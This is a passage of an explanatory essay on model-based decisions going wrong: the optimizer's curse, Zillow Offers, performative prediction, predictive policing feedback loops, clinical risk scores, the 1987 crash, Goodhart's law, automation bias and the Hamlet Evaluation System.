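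If all the schedules were equally good, comparing more of them would only increase the disappointment, from $15,400 to $32,400. In real searches, extra options usually bring less gain and less disappointment than in this example. Google's cooling software, for instance, probably makes nearly identical errors for two nearly identical settings, so its billions of possible actions are equivalent to far fewer independent options.

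### Shrinking the estimates

The standard correction moves each estimate towards a prior mean $m$, the value the firm would expect of a typical option before simulating it:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V_i - m)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the options' true values and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimation errors. In the delivery example, $m$ is zero and the fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ is one half, so the estimate of $45,800 shrinks to $22,900. That is less than the overtime would cost, so the firm keeps its old schedule. If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate causes no further disappointment on average, because each corrected value is already the average true value of options with that estimate and the choice depends only on the estimates.

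When all the errors are equally large, shrinking the estimates lowers what the firm expects of the winner but never changes the ranking. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) draws a related distinction between overestimating the winner and regret, the value lost by not choosing the truly best option. In its simulations of online experiments, picking the highest uncorrected estimate gave the lowest regret, and no single correction method was best for every purpose.

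One alternative, cross-fitting, uses part of the data to pick the winner and the rest to estimate its value. Of the methods tested, it had the least bias when the options were similar. But corrections can make an estimate noisier, sometimes so noisy that a manager can't tell whether the winner beats the existing option.

For a simulator, the closest equivalent is to try the winning option in the real system. Running the simulator again is no substitute, because each run leaves out the same things.

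### When the correction fails

Shrinking is only as accurate as the variances used to calculate it. Suppose the true savings have a standard deviation of $5,000, but the firm still assumes $10,000. The best of 1,000 schedules then appears to save $36,200. The firm shrinks this to $18,100, but the true savings average about $7,200.

Ben-Haim objects to the method because someone has to supply these probabilities. One answer is empirical Bayes, which estimates them from many past or simultaneous estimates. In this case the firm could notice that its 1,000 estimates had a standard deviation of about $11,200 instead of the expected $14,100. It would still need to know how large the simulator's errors are, which it could learn only by comparing simulated results with real outcomes.

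Using the same fraction for every option can also go wrong, because some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose 990 of the schedules are ordinary, with simulator errors of $5,000, and ten are unusual, with errors of $30,000. True savings have a standard deviation of $10,000 in both groups.

| | Best estimate | After one shared correction | After separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
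| Ordinary schedules | $36,200 | $27,100 | $29,000 |
| Unusual schedules | $48,700 | $36,400 | $4,900 |

The separate corrections match the real averages. With the shared correction, the firm would usually pick an unusual schedule worth about a sixth as much as the ordinary alternative. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for experiments at Meta by adjusting the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. They report less bias than existing methods, even when the assumptions are badly wrong.

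Unusual options deserve this suspicion because a model tends to be least accurate far from its data, as the electric van's model was on the motorway. A wider search includes more of these options, and AI agents that plan with learned world models can end up choosing plans that look good because of the model's errors there.

Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. It scores each option by dividing the margin between its estimate and the least acceptable result by the typical size of its error. With a minimum of $30,000, the best ordinary schedule scores (36.2 − 30)/5 = 1.24 and the best unusual one (48.7 − 30)/30 = 0.62, so the firm would choose the ordinary one. With a minimum of $40,000, only the unusual schedule has a positive margin. The difficulty is therefore in choosing the minimum rather than a prior.

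### Portfolios that magnify errors

The curse is stronger when software can combine options in any proportion. Portfolio software often chooses the share of money $w_i$ to put into each investment by maximising expected return minus a penalty for risk. For two stocks with the same volatility $s$ and correlation $\rho$, the best share for stock 1 is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2\gamma s^2 (1-\rho)}$$

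where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the expected returns and $\gamma$ measures the investor's dislike of risk.

Suppose two oil companies' stocks both truly return 6 per cent a year, with a volatility of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.9. The best split is half and half. But even with ten years of data, the estimated difference between their returns is typically off by 2.8 percentage points. If an investor with risk aversion $\gamma = 3$ estimates 7 per cent for one and 5 per cent for the other, the first stock's optimal weight $w_1$ comes out at 133 per cent, which means selling borrowed shares of the second stock to buy more of the first. The predicted return is 7.7 per cent. The true expected return is still 6 per cent, and the volatility is 20.9 per cent, compared with 19.5 for the even split.

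The more closely the stocks are correlated, the smaller $1-\rho$ becomes and the more the formula magnifies an error. With a correlation of zero, the same estimates would give a split of 58 to 42. Richard Michaud, an investment researcher, described such optimisers as maximising estimation error. Shrinkage also reduces the problem. If the true returns of similar companies typically differ by about 1 point, shrinkage leaves only a ninth of the estimated difference, and the split at the original correlation becomes 59 to 41.

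The problem also arises outside finance. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that a decision chosen to minimise average cost on past data will, on average, have a higher true cost than it had on those data. Overfitting in machine learning is a closely related problem.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, used pricing algorithms to make cash offers for homes, which it then repaired and resold. Zillow (2021) announced on 2 November that it would close this business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, the company wrote down the value of its homes by $407.9 million that year because it had unintentionally paid more for them than it later expected to get back. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax, but that figure also includes wages, interest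 and the cost of closing.

Zillow had planned to stay within 2 per cent of breaking even on each home. On an earnings call (Zillow, 2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the result had swung from a gain of 5.76 per cent in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth. For a home sold at the year's average price of $387,600, that is a change from a gain of about $22,300 to a loss of $19,000 to $27,000.

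Zillow attributed the loss to forecast error. It had to predict prices three to six months ahead, and Barton said its forecasts had missed in both directions by more than its models had allowed for. But errors on individual homes cannot explain the loss by themselves. According to Michigan Public, the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter. Zillow's public estimates had a median error of 7.26 per cent for homes not on the market. Zillow Offers had its own pricing algorithms, so this is only a rough guide, but errors of that size would average out to about 0.1 per cent over that many homes, and an average loss of 5 per cent requires errors mostly in the same direction.

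A changing market can produce errors like that, because one mistaken growth rate affects every home. Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said its forecasts had failed to keep up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of 2021. In the second half, prices kept rising, but much more slowly. Zillow could lose money without prices falling. If a company expects growth of 1.5 per cent a month and gets 0.5, its forecast for six months ahead is more than 6 per cent too high. This form of model drift hit Zillow while it was expanding, buying 9,680 homes in a quarter and selling only 3,032.

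The remaining possible cause is adverse selection. Owners know about problems that an algorithm often misses, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour. They can sell elsewhere if the offer is too low, so the offers they accept are disproportionately too high. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers do the selecting.

About 10 per cent of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offers. Suppose the offers had unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of a home's value. Zillow would have paid the right price on average if acceptance had nothing to do with the errors, but would have overpaid by 8.8 per cent if the sellers who accepted were the tenth with the most generous offers. The true figure is probably in between, because many sellers accept for the sake of a quick sale. Even a correlation of 0.3 between the error and the willingness to accept would mean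 overpaying by 2.6 per cent, more than the whole margin Zillow had allowed itself.

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found signs of adverse selection among companies of this kind. The companies avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to price, and earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they did buy. The 2020 analysis predates Zillow's exit, but in a 2022 revision they argue that conditions in 2021 were conducive to adverse selection. Homes were selling so fast through ordinary listings that a quick cash sale had lost much of its appeal. In their model, nearly all the owners who still sell to an algorithm in such a market have homes with hidden faults. Other companies appear to have cut their purchases in late 2021, which is the right response according to the model.

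This is indirect evidence about Zillow. In its announcement and annual report, Zillow attributed the closure to unpredictable prices, limited capacity and other operational problems, not adverse selection, and Buchak and colleagues decline to speculate about why it kept expanding. Kahn (2021), reporting in Fortune on a Bank of America review of more than 300 homes, wrote that Zillow vastly overpaid in some cities, which could reflect local forecast errors or local selection. The losses may also have been smaller than Zillow first feared, since it told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than projected (Zillow, 2022).

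The causes can also reinforce one another. If a forecast is too high everywhere, every offer becomes more generous and more owners accept, so the company buys the most homes when it is overpaying. If it buys 3,000 homes at 5 per cent too little in one period and 9,000 at 5 per cent too much in another, it overpays by 2.5 per cent on average, even though its forecast errors average zero across the two periods.

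Zillow's published figures do not show how much of the loss came from each cause, but the company could have estimated this from the offers that owners declined. Many of those homes later sold to other buyers, so Zillow could have compared its offers with the sale prices, adjusted for the time between offer and sale. A wrong market forecast would have made accepted and declined offers too high by similar amounts, while adverse selection would have made the accepted offers too high by more than the declined ones.

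## When decisions change the system being modelled

A generous offer from Zillow changed which homes the company bought, but not the condition of those homes. Other decisions change the outcome that the model predicts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. A feedback effect is a change in the real system that results from decisions based on a model's output. When the prediction itself causes the change, researchers call it performativity. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an action instead of describing one.

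Changes caused by decisions based on a model can look the same in the data as drift from outside causes, and organisations usually respond to both by retraining the model. That can work, but each new model changes the system again.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. In their framework, an organisation that deploys a model with parameters $\theta$ receives data from a distribution $D(\theta)$, which depends on the model. If the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts a data point $z$, the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

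$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, is the best one for its own data:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Retraining a stable model on the data it produced returns the same model. Under the first definition, changing $\theta$ changes both the predictions and the data, while under the second it changes only the predictions.

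### When retraining settles down

Suppose the paper warehouse starts selling coloured paper. The software forecasts daily sales of $\theta$ cartons. The sales staff tell more customers about the product when they see a higher forecast, so average daily sales are $10 + 0.5\theta$ cartons.

Before anyone sees a forecast, sales average 10 cartons. The software forecasts 10, and sales rise to 15. After retraining, it forecasts 15, and sales rise to 17.5. Each retraining halves the gap between the forecast and the stable point of 20, where $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$. A manager who saw only the errors shrink from 5 cartons to 2.5 to 1.25 might conclude that demand was growing by itself and levelling off.

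Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for this kind of convergence. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. Let $\gamma$ be the least curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ the fastest rate at which its slope can change with the parameters or the data. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

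For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition holds only if the response is weaker than 1. The sales staff's response is 0.5, which satisfies it. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a short cut, and drivers avoid the short cut when the forecast is long, so that a forecast of $\theta$ minutes leads to an average delay of $10 - 1.2\theta$ minutes. The stable forecast, which matches the delay it produces, is about 4.5 minutes. If the app starts with a forecast of 5, retraining on the latest delays gives 4, then 5.2, 3.8, 5.5 and 3.4. Each forecast is on the opposite side of the stable point from the last and a fifth further away. Since a delay cannot be negative, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 10 minutes.

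The app could avoid this by moving its forecast only halfway to the latest average each time, from 5 to 4.5 and then to 4.55. Half steps would not help if the response were +1.2, because forecasts and outcomes would then keep raising each other without limit.

### A stable model can be a poor choice

Now suppose that the extra selling also makes the warehouse's sales less regular, because it brings in large one-off orders. The variance of daily sales includes a term $0.25\theta^2$, on top of a constant $v$ that the forecast does not affect. The performative risk is

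$$PR(\theta) = v + 0.25\theta^2 + (10 - 0.5\theta)^2$$

| Forecast | Average sales | Squared error of the average | Variance due to the forecast | Total, apart from $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Average sales have not changed, so retraining still leads to a forecast of 20. That forecast equals average sales, and every other forecast would do worse on the data that a forecast of 20 produces. Yet its loss is twice that of a forecast of 10, which has the lowest loss even though it is five cartons too low on average.

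In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain why organisations usually find stable models more easily than optimal ones. An organisation can check whether a deployed model is stable using only the data that model produces, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every alternative would perform on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the data, the distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$. Squared error meets that condition only if outcomes are bounded.

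A low performative risk is not always desirable either, because a model can lower its loss by making the world easier to predict. The warehouse probably prefers selling 20 cartons a day to selling 15, however irregular the orders are. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate how a model can gain from predictability with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of $0.5 + \theta$ for heads makes the true chance $0.7 + 0.2\theta$. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, and the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast is 83 per cent. The coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time, but the loss is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to guess.

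A model can influence outcomes even when its predictions closely match them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the data, yet no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate both with hospital models. One predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond to a high risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the prediction looks right. The other predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. If nurses respond with extra follow-up care, the patient stays at home and the prediction looks wrong.

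The hospital wants the second model's warnings to turn out wrong, but the navigation app's self-defeating forecasts help nobody. Accuracy after deployment is therefore not enough to judge whether a model led to good decisions.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will occur so that police can patrol there. Its data include crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover on patrol. Officers discover crimes only where they go, so the forecasts affect which crimes they discover. PredPol, which Los Angeles and other cities have used, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate nearby. Earthquake records do not depend on forecasts in this way, because there are seismographs everywhere. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats this contrast from earlier criticism of the software.

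Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a simple model with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far. If the officer finds a crime, it is added to that area's record, which makes the area more likely to get the next visit.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random. If each area starts with one record, every split is equally likely. When the rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are as close as 10 and 11 per cent.

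That result describes the limit, which can take an enormous number of records to approach. If each of those two areas starts with 100 records, and chance is ignored, the second area receives nine-tenths of the patrols only after about three trillion records. Software that discards old records, as PredPol does, shifts patrols much faster because recent patrols count for more.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled for a 2016 study of PredPol. In one, the true rates of drug crime justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the higher-crime of two districts. When the data included only crimes that patrols discovered, the share approached 100 per cent. When residents' reports had equal weight and matched the true rates, the error was much smaller, and the paper's formula gives a share of about 60 per cent.

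Crime reports do not match true crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation based on Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the true crime rate.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with the older practice of sending officers to places with many past crimes. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what earlier studies had found elsewhere.

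Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, racial differences in arrests did not vary significantly between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm. The simulations show that the loop can occur and what strengthens it, but not how far it has distorted patrols in any real city.

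### Clinical risk scores that look right and cause harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to stop overtreating patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves radiotherapy for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

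Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group are alive after six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 of the fast-growing group do. The model now ranks patients better, and its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would see an improvement even though 20 more patients had died.

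A rising AUROC can mean harm or benefit, depending on whom the hospital treated before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the cases for a model that divides patients into two groups, assuming that the mix of patients stays the same:

| New policy | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
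| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual rates, would reveal the radiotherapy model's error, because the model predicted 40 per cent survival for a group in which 20 per cent survived. But recalibrating it would lower the prediction to 20 per cent, which would seem to justify withholding the treatment. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment, because it cannot have changed any outcomes.

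Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how retraining can entrench such an error. In their illustration, a hospital denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. A model predicts 9 per cent survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital stops giving them ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0 per cent. If ECMO later improves, the hospital will have no data from these patients to show it.

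### Clinical risk scores that look wrong because they work

A useful warning has the opposite problem. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 ward patients for septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. It raises an alert for 100 patients, 50 of whom would go into shock without treatment, as would ten of the other 900. Half the alerts are correct, and the model catches 50 of 60 cases, or 83 per cent.

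Doctors then treat the patients with alerts and prevent 30 cases of shock. The records show 20 cases among the 100 alerts and ten among the rest. Only 20 per cent of the alerts now appear correct, and the model seems to have caught 67 per cent of cases. If the hospital retrained it on these records, the new model would predict a lower risk for such patients, doctors would treat fewer of them, and cases of shock would rise again.

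Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published hospital model to simulate how acting on a model's alerts affects its measured performance. They left the predictions alone and changed some patients' outcomes as if doctors had acted on the alerts. Measured performance fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective. In a further simulation, the observed share of correct alerts was about 65 per cent below its true value when the probability of treatment had risen by only 16 percentage points.

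The fraction of patients without an alert who stay well is still reliable if the model affects doctors only through its alerts. In the example, it is 890 out of 900 both before and after treatment.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. One suspected cause was portfolio insurance, a trading rule that imitated a put option, a contract that protects its owner against falling prices. Funds following the rule sold shares, or futures contracts on a share index, as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose. These trades were supposed to lose less money than the option would have cost.

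The calculation assumed that the fund did not affect the market, which is reasonable for one fund. But by October 1987 investors were managing between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares this way, according to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a first-person account by a participant in one of the inquiries. On the day of the crash, one insurer sold thirteen blocks of two million shares each from General Motors' portfolio, for a total of almost $1.1 billion, according to Financial History (2018).

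Suppose that each fall of 1 per cent makes insurers sell enough to lower prices by another $r$ per cent. An initial fall of 5 per cent then grows to $5/(1-r)$ per cent, which is 5.6 per cent if $r$ is 0.1, 10 per cent if it is 0.5 and 20 per cent if it is 0.75. A test on prices from earlier years, when few funds sold in this way, would give an $r$ close to zero.

Nobody knows what $r$ was that day, and the size of the effect is disputed. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls this explanation, the cascade theory, perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. In this theory, insurers' selling pushed index futures below the price of the underlying shares. Index arbitrageurs then bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

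The US futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), disagreed, arguing that the theory relied on assumptions that might not match actual trading. It described at most a brief technical adjustment that resulted from the general fall in prices rather than causing it. The CFTC oversaw the futures markets that the theory implicated, but it did examine timed trading records from the major brokers. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* takes the middle position that portfolio insurance sped up the crash as early losses led to more selling. Share prices in Tokyo and London also plunged, so American trading rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

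### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the statistical relations in an economic model partly reflect how people respond to current policy, so they may break down when a government uses the model to choose a new policy. For example, past data may show that employment rises when inflation does, because firms mistake higher prices for higher demand for their products. If the government creates inflation every year to exploit this, firms and workers come to expect it, and the gain in employment disappears.

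Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had similarly observed in 1975 that, in monetary policy, a statistical regularity tends to collapse when the authorities rely on it for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful when people aim for it, as when staff work to their targets or loan applicants make their records look better.

Performative prediction makes a weaker assumption about people than Lucas did. He proposed modelling the preferences and constraints behind their behaviour, which should survive a change of policy. Perdomo and colleagues assume only that a small change in the model has a limited effect on the data, without explaining why people react. This assumption lets them calculate when retraining will converge. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) draws the same contrast between performative prediction and models of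 strategic individuals, which start from what each person wants.

Goodhart's law also differs in scope, because it describes relations that weaken, while a self-fulfilling prediction can strengthen one, as in the radiotherapy example. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that nobody needs to manipulate anything, since drivers who follow a recommended route in good faith can congest it.

The original theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, a limitation that becomes clearer in light of Lucas's argument. If drivers gradually learn to distrust the app, the same forecast will produce different traffic next year. Later versions of the theory let the next set of data depend on the current population as well as on the model.

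### Withholding predictions and decisions

The simplest way to test a model without feedback is to hide its output. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this with a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that for six months in 2024 the hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions and hid them from clinicians. Silent deployment tests whether the model predicts well under existing practice, but not whether patients will do better once staff act on its predictions. As *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains, a model that triggers actions is part of a treatment, and ideally hospitals would evaluate it in a randomised trial.

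Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital could instead withhold the output for a few randomly chosen patients for as long as it uses the model. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put those patients at risk once the model is part of standard care.

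In the septic shock example, estimating the true share of correct alerts to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, requires withholding the alerts for about 96 patients. About 29 of them would develop shock that treatment would have prevented.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the effect of treatment separately and using it to correct the measured performance. In the example, treatment prevented 30 cases per 100 alerts. Adding these to the 20 recorded cases gives the true figure of 50. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. But the method needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Without a trial, that estimate depends on the untestable assumption that researchers have accounted for everything that affects both treatment and outcome. The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

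Police could send some patrols to randomly chosen areas, but this would leave fewer for the places where they expect crime. Ensign and colleagues suggest keeping the patrols as they are and discarding some crime records. Suppose two areas both have a crime rate of 10 per cent, and over 100 days an officer visits the first 90 times and the second ten times. The officer will find about nine crimes in the first and one in the second. If the software keeps each record from the first area with a probability of 10 per cent, and each from the second with a probability of 90 per cent, both areas contribute 0.9 records on average. In simulations, this correction kept patrols roughly in proportion to the true crime rates. But it discards more than four-fifths of the records in this example, and it relies on officers discovering crimes at the true rate wherever they go.

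### Estimating how the system responds

An organisation can also measure the response by deliberately varying its predictions. If the warehouse publishes forecasts of 19 and 21 cartons on different days, average sales should be 19.5 and 20.5, a response of 0.5 cartons for each extra carton forecast. Such a small difference in sales is hard to detect. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 5 cartons, estimating the response with a standard error of 0.1 takes 1,250 days at each forecast. With forecasts of 15 and 25, it takes only 50 days at each. But these forecasts are further from the software's best estimate, so they cost more, and they may miss how the response varies between 15 and 25.

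*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses small deliberate changes of this kind to work out how uncertain a repeatedly retrained model is. The usual calculation accounts for only the latest batch of data, but an error in one round changes the next model, which changes the next batch, so part of the error carries over.

In the warehouse, half of each round's error passes to the next. If one batch contributes a variance of $s$, the total after many rounds is $s(1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + \dots) = 1.33s$. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from $s$ alone will therefore contain the stable point only 91 per cent of the time. With a response of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the total variance is $5.3s$ and coverage drops to 61 per cent.

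Gao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated lending market in which higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers. Their results show how often intervals with a nominal confidence of 95 per cent contained the stable point:

| Method | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Train once | 82% | 4% |
| Retrain, ignoring inherited error | 95% | 92% |
| Retrain, including inherited error | 95% | 97% |

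Training once fails because it gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, as if the warehouse had put a narrow interval around 10 when its forecasts were heading for 20. Inherited error mattered only when feedback was strong. It was also minor in a test where a small program learned whether to send each question to a language model's fast or slow mode, using data determined by its own earlier choices. These tests used simulated responses or simplified settings with a known structure, whereas real organisations seldom know how strong the feedback is. A government that can change a tax rate only once every few years will also get very few rounds of data.

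### Anticipating how people will react

A third option is to predict the reaction and allow for it in advance. Perdomo and colleagues treat loan applicants who adjust their records as a special case of their theory. Each applicant weighs the benefit of a better score against the difficulty of changing the record, so applicants respond more strongly when changes are easier. The bank then looks for the rule that works best once applicants have adjusted.

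Adjusting a cut-off to allow for people's reactions works well if everyone reacts alike. If every applicant can temporarily add £500 to a savings account, the bank can raise its cut-off by £500 and approve the same people as before. If only half of them can, the higher cut-off rejects some honest applicants, while the old one approves some who borrowed the money. To avoid both errors, the bank would need to know which applicants can add the money, and applicants have good reason to hide that.

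Organisations often run a pilot to learn how people will react. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a sample can reveal when the people in it, the wider population or both react to the predictions. In the worst case, reactions in the sample make the predictions come true, while reactions in the wider population make them false. Suppose a navigation app tests a new short cut on 200 drivers and finds that it saves ten minutes, as forecast. When 20,000 drivers get the same advice, the short cut jams.

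Rodemann and colleagues also find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. They applied their theory to German labour records from 1975 to 2017, using a model that predicts which job seekers risk long-term unemployment so that job centres can offer them training. The more people the centres assign to training because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee that the model's accuracy in the sample will carry over to the country as a whole. The guarantee only limits the worst-case error, so the actual error may be much smaller.

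## How people and organisations come to trust the model over the evidence

When a model's decision passes through a person before it takes effect, that person can stop a bad one by noticing what the model got wrong. The clerk in the paper warehouse noticed that the shelf was empty and reported it, but the manager believed the stock record. People trust a model over the evidence for several reasons, and sometimes a whole organisation makes them do so.

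### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output over other available evidence. It can cause omission errors, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alert, as happened at FirstEnergy in 2003. It can also cause commission errors, in which a person follows a recommendation that other evidence contradicts.

In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and responded to certain readings. The gauges were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that told them when to respond and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it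 about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

Experts also come to trust the model over the evidence. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms while a supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
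|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, but that can hardly explain a fall from 80 to 20 per cent.

Following a good system is often sensible. Suppose an aid is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person judging alone is right in 80, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23 cases, and the aid will be right in 19 of them, so someone with no further evidence should defer to it. But if the person can look more closely at those 23 cases, they can catch four of the aid's five errors. The students' mistake was to defer when a glance at an accurate gauge would have shown whether the aid was right.

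### Surrogation

Surrogation means treating a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Suppose the paper warehouse wants to give reliable service, and its dashboard shows the share of orders that leave on the day they arrive. An office orders 40 cartons for a single delivery, but only 30 are ready. A manager who remembers the goal phones the customer, while one who equates the dashboard figure with good service sends 30 cartons today and ten tomorrow. Surrogation differs from the deliberate gaming people often mean when they cite Goodhart's law, because the manager may believe that service has improved.

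In two experiments, *Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found that managers used measures as substitutes for the strategy behind them, a tendency called surrogation, and did so less when their pay depended on several measures of the same goal. Several measures can disagree, which may remind managers that none of them is the goal itself. The same researchers' follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found less surrogation among managers who had helped choose the strategy.

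One explanation is that measures are concrete and goals are abstract. This fits the results of *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, in which brain regions that respond more to concrete than to abstract words also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. However, the experiment tested how people process phrases, not what they then decide.

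### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In January 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System, an early dashboard that tracked how far the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside. Every month a US adviser in each district graded its hamlets from A (fully pacified) to E, and computers in Saigon compiled the results. According to *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), the system reduced the grades of 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets a month to a single "overall pacification number" for the highest defence officials.

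*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), done under an army contract, checked the advisers' grades. Vietnamese students interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets across 28 districts, and analysts turned the answers into grades. The advisers' average grade was within one letter of the analysts' in 20 districts, more than one letter better in seven and more than one letter worse in one. The study called the system basically sound.

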